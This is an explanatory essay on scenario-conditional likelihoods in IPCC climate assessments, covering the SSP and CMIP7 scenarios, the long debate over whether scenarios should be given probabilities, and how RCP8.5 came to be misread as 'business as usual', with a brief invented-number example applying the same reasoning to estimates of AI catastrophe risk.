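# Scenario-conditional likelihood statements for risks that depend on human choices

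## What is a likelihood conditional on a scenario, and how do climate assessments produce one?

A scenario-conditional likelihood is the probability of an outcome if the world follows a stated scenario. A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future might develop, not a prediction. Assessors use these likelihoods for risks that depend on human decisions as well as on how nature or a technology behaves. Climate change is the standard case. Warming by 2100 depends on physics and on decades of decisions about energy, land and policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, assigns probabilities to the physical response but not to the decisions. The risk of AI catastrophe, meaning very large-scale harm from AI up to human extinction or permanent loss of control, also depends on human choices.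 But people who estimate it often give a single number (informally, their P(doom)) without stating which choices they have assumed.

The IPCC's assessment of 2°C of warming is a simple example of a likelihood conditional on a scenario. In the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, which opens the IPCC's report on the physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues assess whether warming will pass 2°C this century under each of five emissions scenarios. Passing 2°C is "extremely unlikely" under the very low emissions scenario (SSP1-1.9), "unlikely" under the low one (SSP1-2.6) and "extremely likely" under the intermediate one (SSP2-4.5). For the high and very high scenarios (SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5), they state that warming would pass 2°C, without using a likelihood term.

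Each of those words stands for a fixed range of probabilities. "Extremely unlikely" means 0–5%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "extremely likely" 95–100%. The other terms are "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), "very unlikely" (0–10%), "about as likely as not" (33–66%), "more likely than not" (above 50%), "likely" (66–100%), "very likely" (90–100%) and "virtually certain" (99–100%). The ranges nest inside one another, so an event described as "unlikely" could have a chance of one in four or one in fifty.

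In the scenario names, SSP stands for Shared Socio-economic Pathway, one of five storylines about how societies develop. The digit after it identifies the storyline: 1 for sustainability, 2 for middle of the road, 3 for regional rivalry, 4 for inequality, and 5 for development on fossil fuels. The number after the hyphen is the approximate radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, which measures how strongly human activity pushes the planet's energy balance towards warming. SSP2-4.5, for example, is a middle-of-the-road world with a forcing of about 4.5 in 2100. The warming figures in the table come from the same assessment's chapter on future global climate, IPCC (2021).

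| Scenario | Emissions | Warming in 2081–2100 above 1850–1900, °C (very likely range) | Passing 2°C this century | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | very low | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) | extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| SSP1-2.6 | low | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) | unlikely | 0–33% |
| SSP2-4.5 | intermediate | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) | extremely likely | 95–100% |
| SSP3-7.0 | high | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) | would happen | none given |
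| SSP5-8.5 | very high | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) | would happen | none given |

### From storyline to assessed range

Turning a story about society into a statement that an outcome is "extremely unlikely" takes several stages. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for the newest scenarios. The 2021 statements came from broadly the same procedure, which took years.

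Researchers start with a storyline, which combines numbers for population, economic growth and education with looser assumptions about technology and international cooperation. They revise the numbers as the world changes. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the 2024 update of the middle-of-the-road storyline has a population of 9.9 billion in 2100, a billion more than the version from about 2013.

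An integrated assessment model, which is a computer model of the energy system, land use and the economy, then converts the storyline into emissions. It calculates how much coal, gas, solar power, farmland and other resources the world would use, given the storyline, technology costs and an assumption about climate policy. Several research groups have such models, and the results differ even for the same scenario, so the coordinators choose one run per scenario, called the marker, to use in the next step.

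Modellers harmonise the marker's emissions before a climate model uses them, adjusting the series so that it joins the historical record without a jump in the first year. The 2026 set joins the record at 2023. The previous set joined it at 2015, so several of its "future" years had already passed when the climate results appeared. Modellers also use simple climate models and an atmospheric chemistry model to convert the emissions into atmospheric concentrations, which some climate models need as input.

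Next, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has modelling groups around the world run the same experiments on their own Earth system models, which are large simulations of atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the simulations for the 2021 report, and CMIP7 will supply them for the next one. The runs take a lot of computing time, which is the main reason a scenario set has only five or seven members. Emulators, which are much simpler models, fill some of the gaps. They are tuned to reproduce what the large models or the wider evidence imply for a few quantities, such as global temperature, and are fast enough to run thousands of times.

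The last stage, turning this output into a probability, takes considerable judgment. The climate models are not independent, since some share entire components, and as a group the CMIP6 models are more sensitive to greenhouse gases than other evidence supports. The IPCC chapter team therefore combined two estimates instead of reading a probability directly off the spread of the models. For the first, they took three published methods that narrow the CMIP6 projections by checking each model's simulated past warming against observations, and averaged the results at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For the second, they ran an emulator set to the assessment's own estimate of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), which was 3°C with a very likely range of 2–5°C. They then averaged the two estimates with equal weight.

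That produces warming relative to 1995–2014. To express it relative to 1850–1900, they added the 0.85°C of warming between the two periods, along with the uncertainty in that figure and an allowance for natural fluctuation. They treated these uncertainties as independent and added them in quadrature (the square root of the sum of their squares), so the total uncertainty is only slightly larger than its largest component.

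The 2°C statements can be checked against the resulting crossing dates. The team defined a crossing as the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the threshold. Under SSP2-4.5, the central estimate is 2043–2062, and the slow end of the range, with only 5% of the probability beyond it, is 2075–2094. That is still within the century, so the chance of crossing is at least 95%. Under SSP1-2.6, the fast end crosses in 2031–2050 but the central estimate never does, so the probability is between 5% and 50%. The team called this crossing "unlikely", which lowers the upper limit to 33%. Under SSP1-1.9, not even the fast end crosses, so a crossing is "extremely unlikely".

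The weights in this procedure are a matter of judgment. In its previous assessment, the IPCC used a cruder rule for the same problem. It labelled the range covering 90% of the model results only "likely", because it judged that the models do not represent every source of error. Probabilities for the physics also rest on a good deal of expert judgment, but unlike a probability for the scenario, they are constrained by observations and physical theory.

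### What enters the range and what does not

IPCC assessments divide the uncertainty in a projection among the scenario, the climate's response and internal variability. The response differs between models because nobody knows exactly how clouds, oceans and other parts of the climate system will react. Internal variability is the fluctuation that the climate produces without any outside influence, and it moves a 20-year global average temperature by only about 0.15°C. The assessed range includes uncertainty from the response and internal variability, and the response accounts for most of its width. It excludes uncertainty about the scenario because each range is for a single scenario.

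Allan and colleagues are explicit about this: "the feasibility or likelihood of individual scenarios are not part of the assessment". They add that the IPCC is neutral on the assumptions underlying the storylines and that the storylines do not cover every possibility. At a 2023 workshop in Bangkok, which IPCC (2023) records without the panel's endorsement, a discussion group drew the line in the same place. The likelihood attaches to physical outcomes under a narrative, "not the narrative itself". The group thought it impossible to define the likelihood of any one scenario, though possible to put bounds on the range. (Other researchers do assign such probabilities, and whether the IPCC should is in dispute.)

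As early as 2007, the IPCC's *The definition and purpose of scenarios* distinguished scenarios from two other kinds of study. Scenarios are plausible and coherent descriptions. "Best-guess" studies look for the most likely outcome, and probabilistic studies attach an explicit likelihood to emissions, "albeit one with a substantial subjective component".

The range also omits other sources of uncertainty, for less principled reasons. The CMIP6 experiments account only partly, or not at all, for uncertainty in future volcanic eruptions, solar output, and slow feedbacks such as those from land ice. The dates for crossing 1.5°C are conditional on no major volcanic eruption in the near term. The range does not account for further pandemics, nuclear war, an asteroid impact or fundamental technological change such as fusion power. A reader who takes "extremely unlikely" under SSP1-1.9 at face value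 accepts all of these omissions as further conditions, most of which are not stated in the sentence.

A scenario-conditional likelihood also depends on whether the experiment prescribes carbon dioxide emissions or the concentration in the air. Until now the scenario experiments prescribed the concentration. Forests, soils and oceans absorb part of what people emit, and how much they will absorb in a warmer world is uncertain, so fixing the concentration removes that uncertainty from the experiment. In CMIP7 most runs will start from emissions instead, and the model will calculate the concentration. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this to widen the range of concentrations and represent the real uncertainty better. A wider range would reflect the new condition rather than a change in the climate. Likelihoods from these runs will be conditional on a path of emissions, which are closer than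 concentrations to what governments control.

Two likelihoods conditional on nominally the same scenario may not be comparable, and the width of a range depends partly on what its makers chose to hold fixed.

### The seven scenarios for the next assessment

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment, and the emissions data followed on 1 September. The scenarios' names now describe the course of emissions. Results from the Earth system models were not yet available, so Hausfather ran the seven scenarios through 841 versions of an emulator called FaIR. Together, these versions match the 2021 assessment's estimate of climate sensitivity and the record of past warming.

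| Scenario | Storyline | What it assumes | Net CO2 emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | emissions as high as plausible, with a rollback of climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | close to High until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | SSP2 | policies frozen as they stood in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
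| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | SSP2 | warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | SSP1 | 1.5°C at the end of the century, with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | a larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then large removals of CO2 from the air | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

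The High-to-Low and Medium scenarios reach nearly the same temperature because they emit nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide, even though the first describes a rich, fossil-fuelled world that reverses course late and the second a world that continues the policies of 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the storylines "illustrative" because many different societies could produce the same emissions. A likelihood conditional on a scenario is therefore, for most purposes, conditional only on its emissions and land use. Each of the seven markers also comes from a different integrated assessment model, so some of the difference between two rows may come from the models rather than the scenarios.

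Van Vuuren and colleagues include only plausible scenarios in the set, meaning those with a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They concede that this judgment is subjective, and they assign no probabilities because doing so takes methodological choices that the research community does not widely share. They designed High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to be "as low as plausible", so they expect people to regard these two as less likely than the scenarios in between. By the same standard, they now judge the emissions of the old SSP5-8.5 scenario implausible, which is why the top of the new range is 3.3°C, compared with the 4.7°C that the same emulator gives for SSP5-8.5.

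Earlier scenario sets included baselines with no climate policy, so that researchers could measure the effect of adding some. The new set has no such baselines, and its scenarios instead start from existing policies and explore what follows if governments keep, strengthen or weaken them. The High scenario deliberately departs from current trends by assuming that countries turn inward, cooperation collapses and renewable energy stops getting cheaper. Despite its high emissions, it is not a no-policy or "business-as-usual" scenario.

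The nearest thing to a baseline is now Medium. It counts only policies that governments had officially put in place as of 2025. National pledges under the Paris Agreement and net-zero targets stay out unless actual policy backs them, so in Medium the world misses its own combined pledges for 2030. Existing policies then continue, and no new ones arrive for the rest of the century. Nobody expects this. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that Medium "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario", and Hausfather thinks further strengthening likely, going by the past two decades, though he points to the United States under Donald Trump as a case of the reverse. The use of freezing policy is that it gives a fixed point: the gap between Medium and Low is what strengthening would buy, and the gap between Medium and High is what a rollback would cost. (What deserves to count as "no change" is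 partly a value judgment.)

Probabilities conditional on the Medium scenario are as precise as any in the 2021 statements. In the central estimate, warming passes 2°C around 2050. The chance of reaching 4°C is about 3% by 2100 and about one in four by 2150. Under Very Low, the chance that warming ever passes 2°C is around 30%. Its predecessor, SSP1-1.9, was rated "extremely unlikely" to pass 2°C, but Very Low emits almost three times as much carbon dioxide from 2024 on, and its figure comes from one emulator's spread rather than the IPCC's blended range.

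All seven scenarios assume that climate change does not affect farming, energy use, economic growth or ecosystems, which is known to be false. So in the High scenario, people go on producing and burning fuel through more than 3°C of warming as if it did them no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues give two reasons why the integrated assessment teams leave these effects out. Other researchers use the scenarios to estimate damage, and would count it twice if the emissions already reflected it. The models also represent so few kinds of damage that including them would give a partial and somewhat arbitrary result. The previous round of scenarios left out the same effects. An IPCC diagram of the whole chain has a dashed arrow from impacts back to society, for an influence that the scenarios did not yet include. Even the judgment that a scenario is plausible is therefore conditional on there being no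 climate damage, and this condition matters most for High.

The scenario designers wrote human reactions to climate damage into two of the storylines, although no equation in the models produces these reactions. In Medium-to-Low, political resistance to climate policy weakens as the visible impacts mount. The late turn in High-to-Low could likewise come from policy that responds to observed impacts.

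### Conditional and overall probability

The conditional probability of an outcome given a scenario, written P(outcome | scenario), is the probability that the outcome occurs if the scenario does. The bar reads "given". The overall probability, or unconditional estimate, is the probability with uncertainty about human choices included. A standard rule connects them:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{scenario}_i) \times P(\text{scenario}_i)$$

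An outcome's overall probability is its probability under each scenario multiplied by the probability of that scenario, summed over all scenarios. The IPCC gives probabilities for outcomes under each scenario but does not give probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

The rule holds only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. The IPCC's five scenarios and the new seven don't meet this condition, because each is a single path within a continuous range of possible emissions. To use the rule with them, an analyst has to make a further judgment about how to sort all possible futures into groups, then let one scenario represent each group and treat P(scenario) as the probability of the whole group.

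Because the overall probability is a weighted average, it lies between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities. This barely narrows the probability of passing 2°C this century, since the conditional probabilities run from under 5% to practically certain, and the overall figure depends on the weights. Some other outcomes differ so little between scenarios that the weights hardly matter, and a conditional statement can serve as an overall one. Allan and colleagues judge it likely that the Arctic Ocean will be practically free of sea ice in at least one September before 2050 under all five scenarios. Average warming over 2021–2040 has a central estimate of 1.5°C in four of the scenarios and 1.6°C in the fifth. Keeping the scenarios separate matters when human choices make a large difference to the result.

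The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts each consider two scenarios, strong governance of AI and weak governance, and think them equally likely. Expert A puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% under strong governance and 25% under weak. Expert B puts it at 15% either way, perhaps because B thinks that the danger lies in technical facts that regulation cannot reach. Their overall probabilities are:

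- A: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 2.5% + 12.5% = 15%
- B: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 15% = 7.5% + 7.5% = 15%

A and B both put the overall risk at 15%, so a survey that collected only that figure would show them in full agreement. But they disagree sharply about how much governance would change the risk, which is what a legislator would most want to know. A thinks that moving from weak to strong governance would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, while B thinks it would have no effect.

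The overall figures also behave differently over time. Suppose a treaty makes strong governance look 80% likely. A's overall probability falls to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%, while B's stays at 15%. A has changed only a forecast about politics, but someone who sees just the two totals, 15% one year and 9% the next, cannot tell whether A now thinks AI is safer or strong governance is more likely. Two people can also report different totals while agreeing about AI. A colleague who accepts both of A's conditional figures but thinks strong governance is 95% likely would report 6% overall, less than half of A's original 15%.

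## Should the scenarios themselves be given probabilities?

Combining conditional likelihoods into an overall probability requires a probability for each scenario, which the IPCC does not provide. Researchers have argued about whether it should since 2000, when the panel published a large set of emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them more likely than the others.

The IPCC used one baseline scenario in 1990 and six by 2000. Girod (2006) traces this increase in *Why six baseline scenarios?*, drawing on interviews with the people who wrote the scenarios. The six appeared in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which built them from four storylines that differ in how far the world globalises and whether people prioritise economic growth or the environment and equality. None of the six included climate policy. Two of them, A1FI and B1, became central to the dispute.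 Both describe rich, globalised worlds with low population growth. In A1FI (for "fossil intensive"), people keep burning coal, oil and gas, and carbon dioxide in the air triples by 2100. In B1, they move to services and clean technology, and incomes become more equal.

Six modelling groups turned the storylines into 40 scenarios. O'Neill (2003), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections*, points out that annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from lower than when the scenarios were written to five times as high. The IPCC combined 35 of the scenarios with climate models and reported warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century, but did not indicate where in that range warming would probably fall. The scenario authors called their scenarios "equally sound". They argued that accurate prediction of emissions is "virtually impossible" because emissions come from a complex system that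 nobody understands well, and that some of the uncertainty comes from things researchers don't know they have left out, which nobody can quantify.

### The argument for assigning them

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected to leaving scenarios without probabilities in *Nature* in 2001 and for years afterwards. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, starts from the usual definition of risk as probability times consequence, and argues that a list of possible consequences leaves out the probability. Politicians who have to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water need to know how likely the bad scenarios are, and if scientists won't tell them, they will have to "guess about what they think the experts think". Schneider accepted that the probabilities would be subjective and might deserve little confidence. He wanted them for whole storylines,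 because he accepted that any single scenario, as one of infinitely many possible paths, has a probability of zero.

Pittock, Jones and Mitchell took the same side later in 2001 in "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change", published in *Nature*. Webster, Babiker and colleagues (2002) added the argument that has lasted best, in *Uncertainty in emissions projections for climate models*. They wrote that somebody will judge the likelihood of the scenarios, and that the only open question is "when and by whom". They argued that experts should therefore do it, using formal methods that reduce known biases in how people judge odds. They saw one practical advantage in leaving likelihoods out, which is that authors with very different views of the world can each have their scenario in the set without deadlocking the work.

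One claim is that users will weight the scenarios whatever the IPCC does, and the other is that experts would weight them better.

O'Neill reports that by 2001 researchers had given each of the IPCC's scenarios the same probability to produce a probabilistic temperature forecast. The result of equal weighting depends on which scenarios the designers happened to include, so it is not a neutral choice. The central estimates of warming average about 2.8°C across the five scenarios in the IPCC's 2021 assessment and about 2.3°C across the seven scenarios of 2026. The two sets of figures come from slightly different methods and dates, but that does not account for a gap that size. Part of the drop reflects a changed view of which high-end scenarios are plausible. Part of it arises because the designers included three scenarios near the Paris Agreement's temperature goals so that researchers could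 study overshoot and recovery, not because they thought such futures likely.

Schneider's evidence for the second claim is much weaker. In his talks he asked audiences whether "egalitarian sharing (B1)" was more probable than "business as usual/personal gain (A1FI)". Of the thousands of people who raised their hands over the years, no more than half a dozen favoured B1. He called this informal, but was confident that a proper study would find the same. However, the labels strongly influence the answer, and the choice leaves out everything between the two extremes. A1FI also looks much less like business as usual today. When Hausfather ran it through the same emulator as the 2026 scenarios, it gave 4.6°C of warming in 2100, against 3.3°C for the highest scenario that their designers consider plausible. B1 may still have been the less likely of the two, but the show of hands was poor evidence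 that A1FI was likely.

Schneider also drew a comparison with asteroids when colleagues told him that a social future is unknowable. He asked them why everybody isn't working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. The reason is that people know the odds are tiny, about one in 100 million per year. The comparison shows that odds matter for setting priorities, but not that anyone can estimate them for emissions. The asteroid figure rests on a record of several impacts over 600 million years, none of which involved a human decision.

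### The argument against

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the 2000 scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature* in 2001. As O'Neill summarises it, they thought assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios was infeasible and inappropriate. Emissions depend on population, economic growth, technology, farming, diets and more. An analyst would need a probability distribution for each, plus further probabilities for how they affect one another, and the uncertainty would become unmanageable. Trying anyway would probably produce "spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion" that would lead people to dismiss the uncertainty instead of facing it.

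Complexity is a weaker reason to withhold probabilities from scenarios than it seems. The climate system also has many interacting parts, some of them missing from every model, and the IPCC still gives probabilities for its response to emissions. Analysts can also use an economic model to represent most of the interactions and put probability distributions only on the inputs that matter most.

The better version of the argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that social futures differ in kind from physical uncertainty. Climate sensitivity already has a value, which more observations should help narrow down, whereas emissions in 2080 have no value yet because they depend on decisions nobody has made. Some readers of the assessment will make those decisions, and a published probability could influence them. This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously rule out giving probabilities,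 since forecasters give odds on elections, which also depend on free choices. Election forecasters can draw on many earlier elections, though, and there is no comparable set of past cases for emissions over this century. The difference in kind may therefore be a difference in how much evidence there is, in which case the right response could be to give very wide distributions rather than none.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) shifted the debate from whether experts can produce these probabilities to whether decisions need them. They argued that climate policy involves deep uncertainty, where decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on at least one of the following: the right model of the system, the probabilities to feed into it, or the values by which to rank the results. In that situation, a probability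 distribution agreed by experts could do harm. It may describe the world badly and lead people to misallocate resources. Decision-makers will also tend to believe whichever experts produce probabilities that suit their existing priorities, and people tend to treat a number as a fact about the world even when it summarises little more than an assumption.

Their alternative reverses the usual order. In what they call "predict-then-act", experts settle the probabilities and then rank policies by expected results. In "assess-risk-of-policy", analysts start with a policy, run it through thousands of possible futures, and identify those in which it does badly. Then they look for cheap ways to hedge against those futures. They use probabilities only at the end, to describe the few risks that remain.

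A simple case, with invented numbers, shows how this can get round a disagreement. A port can raise its sea wall now for $10 million. If emissions turn out high, the old wall will let in floods that cost $100 million, and otherwise it will hold. Raising the wall pays, on average, if

$$P(\text{high emissions}) > \frac{10}{100} = 10\%$$

If one expert thinks high emissions are 20% likely and another thinks 60%, both would raise the wall, so the port doesn't need to find out who is right. If a third expert says 5%, which is too low to justify raising the wall, the port does need to find out. The method reduces how much anyone has to know about a scenario's probability, sometimes to almost nothing, but it doesn't always remove the need for an estimate.

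Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the one they criticise, since analysts choose which models, futures and policies to include. They also think predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can set firm bounds on a problem, or where there is little room to hedge. They object to a consensus distribution issued by the IPCC, which leaves individual teams free to publish their own distributions and readers free to see how much these differ. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) set out both sides without choosing between them, and noted that every method of assigning probabilities to emissions requires subjective judgment about how to weight different futures.

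### How a probabilistic projection is built

Webster and colleagues' 2002 projection is a good example of what Schneider was asking for. They first tested which inputs to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) model of the world economy had the most effect on emissions. That left twelve uncertain inputs, which they sorted into eight groups that could vary independently.

Next they needed a probability distribution for each. For most of them, such as methane emissions from farming, they used published estimates. They asked five economists, two of whom were co-authors of the paper, about two of the most important, the growth of labour productivity and the rate at which energy use per unit of output falls for reasons other than prices. Each economist gave a low, middle and high figure, and the team combined the answers with equal weight. For China the result was initial economic growth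 of 5.2% a year, with a 95% range of 1.7–8.5%.

The full model was too slow to run thousands of times, so they fitted a simpler equation to its results. They then drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs, calculated emissions for each, and read the probabilities off the spread. To see what the emissions would do to the climate, they put a low, a median and a high case through MIT's climate model:

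| Case | CO2 in the air in 2100, parts per million | Warming from 1990 to 2100, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2.5% chance of less CO2 emitted) | 465 | 0.9 |
| Median | 662 | 2.2 |
| High (2.5% chance of more CO2 emitted) | 1,090 | 4.0 |

The temperatures leave out uncertainty about the climate itself, so the real 95% range would be wider. In the same climate model, the IPCC's six main scenarios gave 1.3–3.6°C. A reader of the IPCC's scenarios alone could not have seen that four of the six had carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 well below Webster and colleagues' median, yet five of the six had at least as much warming as their median case. The main reason was sulphur pollution, which cools the planet. All six IPCC scenarios had it falling steadily after about 2040, on the assumption that governments everywhere would clean up their air. Webster and colleagues also gave some probability to governments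 not doing so.

But while they put odds on whether governments would act against sulphur, they did not do so for action against carbon dioxide, which was the choice their readers cared most about. Their distribution assumes no climate policy, so it too is conditional on a human choice and gives no overall probability of warming. They wrote that seeing the effect of a policy would require repeating the exercise with the policy included and comparing the two distributions.

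O'Neill proposed a compromise that makes this kind of condition explicit. He would give probabilities to what happens within a storyline but not to the storylines themselves. Income growth this century is hard to predict, partly because nobody knows whether trade barriers will rise or fall. It is a bit easier to predict if we assume they will fall. O'Neill tried this approach with population by matching distributions of birth rates, death rates and migration to each of the IPCC's storylines and deriving a range of populations for each. He then scaled emissions to match, which he admits is an oversimplification. The results can show that a scenario fits its own storyline badly. They also give some indication of which storylines are likelier in terms of population, so the two kinds of probability are not quite as separate as the proposal suggests.

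Three more recent projections go further, and Van Vuuren and colleagues cite them in explaining their own decision not to publish probabilities. Liu and Raftery (2021) worked country by country and concluded that the rate of emissions cuts would have to rise by 80% beyond national pledges to meet the 2°C target. Rennert and colleagues (2022) projected population, economic growth and emissions together to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more tonne of emissions. Moore and colleagues (2022) made the biggest change by treating public opinion and climate policy as parts of the same system as the climate, so that their model projects policy instead of assuming it. An overall probability of the kind that Webster and colleagues stopped short of giving requires this step. The resulting probabilities can be no more reliable than the model's equations for how opinion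 shifts and how governments respond to it, which are interactions that Grübler and Nakićenović thought nobody could quantify.

Another approach is to use several models to estimate how likely existing scenarios are. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* describes an attempt with five sets of simulations from four integrated assessment models. In these simulations, SSP5-8.5 came out as unlikely in the second half of the century, but the most likely scenario differed between models. The small number of models and the lack of a common design limit confidence in both results, though the first seems more reliable.

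Experts also disagree about the probabilities. Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* reviews five years of studies and finds a median of 2.7°C of warming in 2100 if today's policies continue. He considers emissions below that path considerably more likely than policies staying frozen. But he also cites a survey by Wynes and colleagues (2024) in which 58% of the IPCC authors who responded saw at least an even chance of 3°C or more by 2100. Many IPCC authors therefore do have an overall probability in mind, and a good number of them expect more warming than the studies project. If the IPCC published probabilities, it would have to average over that disagreement or report it. Reporting it seems more useful, and would answer part of Lempert and colleagues' complaint about consensus numbers.

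### Whether "plausible" is already a probability

Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give their scenarios probabilities because researchers disagree on the judgments involved, and they leave the question to others. But they require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that it has a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring.

This reads clearly as a probability statement, though a very coarse one, because it sorts futures into those above some threshold of likelihood and those below it. The team also adds a rough ranking by expecting people to see the highest and lowest scenarios as less likely than the ones in between. As Schneider pointed out, a single path has a probability of zero, so the statement has to be about a range of similar paths, which is the grouping a proper distribution would need.

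The threshold for calling a chance negligible is missing. A 1% chance would be negligible for a picnic but not for a nuclear accident, so the threshold depends on what is at stake as well as on the evidence. Calling the High scenario plausible and less likely than the middle scenarios is consistent with futures like it having a 2% chance of happening or a 20% chance. Hausfather's emulator runs give about a 60% chance that High leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2150. Futures like High would therefore add about 1 percentage point to the overall chance of passing 4°C if their probability is 2%, and 12 points if it is 20%.

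The IPCC has itself judged the likelihood of scenarios. Allan and colleagues kept such judgments out of the 2021 report on physical science. *Mitigation of Climate Change*, the 2022 companion report on cutting emissions from the same round of assessment, states that high-end scenarios "have become considerably less likely" but "cannot be ruled out". Hausfather quotes this as a sign of a general move away from such scenarios. In practice, the IPCC seems more reluctant to give scenarios numerical probabilities than to judge their likelihood in words.

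### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The history of RCP8.5 shows what can happen when a scenario is published without a clear likelihood. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) recount it in detail in *Factcheck*. RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways that researchers published around 2011 for use in climate models, and the 8.5 is its forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. It was a baseline without climate policy, and its designers placed it near the 90th percentile of baselines in the research literature. The median baseline had forcing closer to 7 watts per square metre and about 4°C of warming. The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave a best estimate of 4.3°C by 2081–2100 for RCP8.5.

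The pathway did not look absurd at the time, because global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and the alternatives were expensive in most countries. But its place at the 90th percentile of published baselines did not mean there was a 10% chance of something worse, since the percentile reflects only what modellers chose to publish, and they publish extreme scenarios for many reasons. The IPCC had warned in 2000 that such statistics "do not imply probability of occurrence".

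Many researchers then wrongly treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing about climate change. The mistake is understandable, because a scenario without climate policy is a baseline, and "baseline" sounds like what happens by default. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to develop the pathways and later led the 2026 team, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and had never been a likely outcome.

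In 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi pointed out that RCP8.5 needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but then their growth flattened, and they have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the criticism to a wider audience with a *Nature* article, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". They objected to the label because nobody had designed RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, to show the most likely result of having no policy.

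Others thought the scenario was still worth running. Some dangers appear only at high levels of warming, so researchers need a scenario that reaches those levels to study them. Warming could also release more carbon from soils and forests than models assume, in which case moderate emissions would produce the concentrations expected from higher ones. Hausfather notes that under the highest published estimates of this effect, the emissions of RCP4.5 could lead to the concentrations of RCP6.0, the next pathway up. These are decent reasons to use a high scenario, but they don't justify calling it business as usual.

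In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 to be implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. Chris Smith, another member of the team, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". This is compatible with van Vuuren's remark that it was never likely, since an unlikely scenario can still be plausible.

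On 16 May President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections, "(RCP8.5)", were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues found several errors in this. The IPCC had made no such admission. It does not produce the scenarios or decide when to retire them, and the people who do had not called RCP8.5 wrong. A scenario is also not a prediction. The projection was that the world would warm by about 4.3°C if emissions followed RCP8.5, which is not made false by emissions taking another course. An executive order that Trump had signed a year earlier correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

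The episode gives some support to both Schneider and his opponents. The scenario came without a probability, and its users supplied one, as Schneider and Webster had said they would. But many of those users were climate researchers publishing in scientific journals, so the episode is weak evidence that experts can be relied on to get the probabilities right. It is also unclear whether a published number would have stopped them. The designers had said where RCP8.5 stood among other baselines, and people still called it business as usual, though a plain statement that it was unlikely, repeated wherever the scenario appeared, would have been harder to miss.

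It is unclear how much of the fall in expected emissions is real progress and how much is the correction of a misreading. Hausfather estimated in September 2026 that progress probably accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path implied by current policies, and that the rest reflects a baseline that was never particularly likely. He did not explain how he arrived at the split, which depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker put baseline warming at 3.5°C and 3.6°C respectively. The new Medium scenario, at 2.9°C, is 0.6–0.7°C below those baselines, which is close to his figure. But it is 1.1°C below the 4°C median baseline in the literature when RCP8.5 came out, and by that measure progress explains most of the gap. In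 his earlier review, Hausfather called the split "to a large degree unknowable", because a century dominated by coal seemed much more plausible in the mid-2000s than it does now, and it is hard to rule out that it could have happened.

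## Which parts of AI risk are choices, and whose choices are they?

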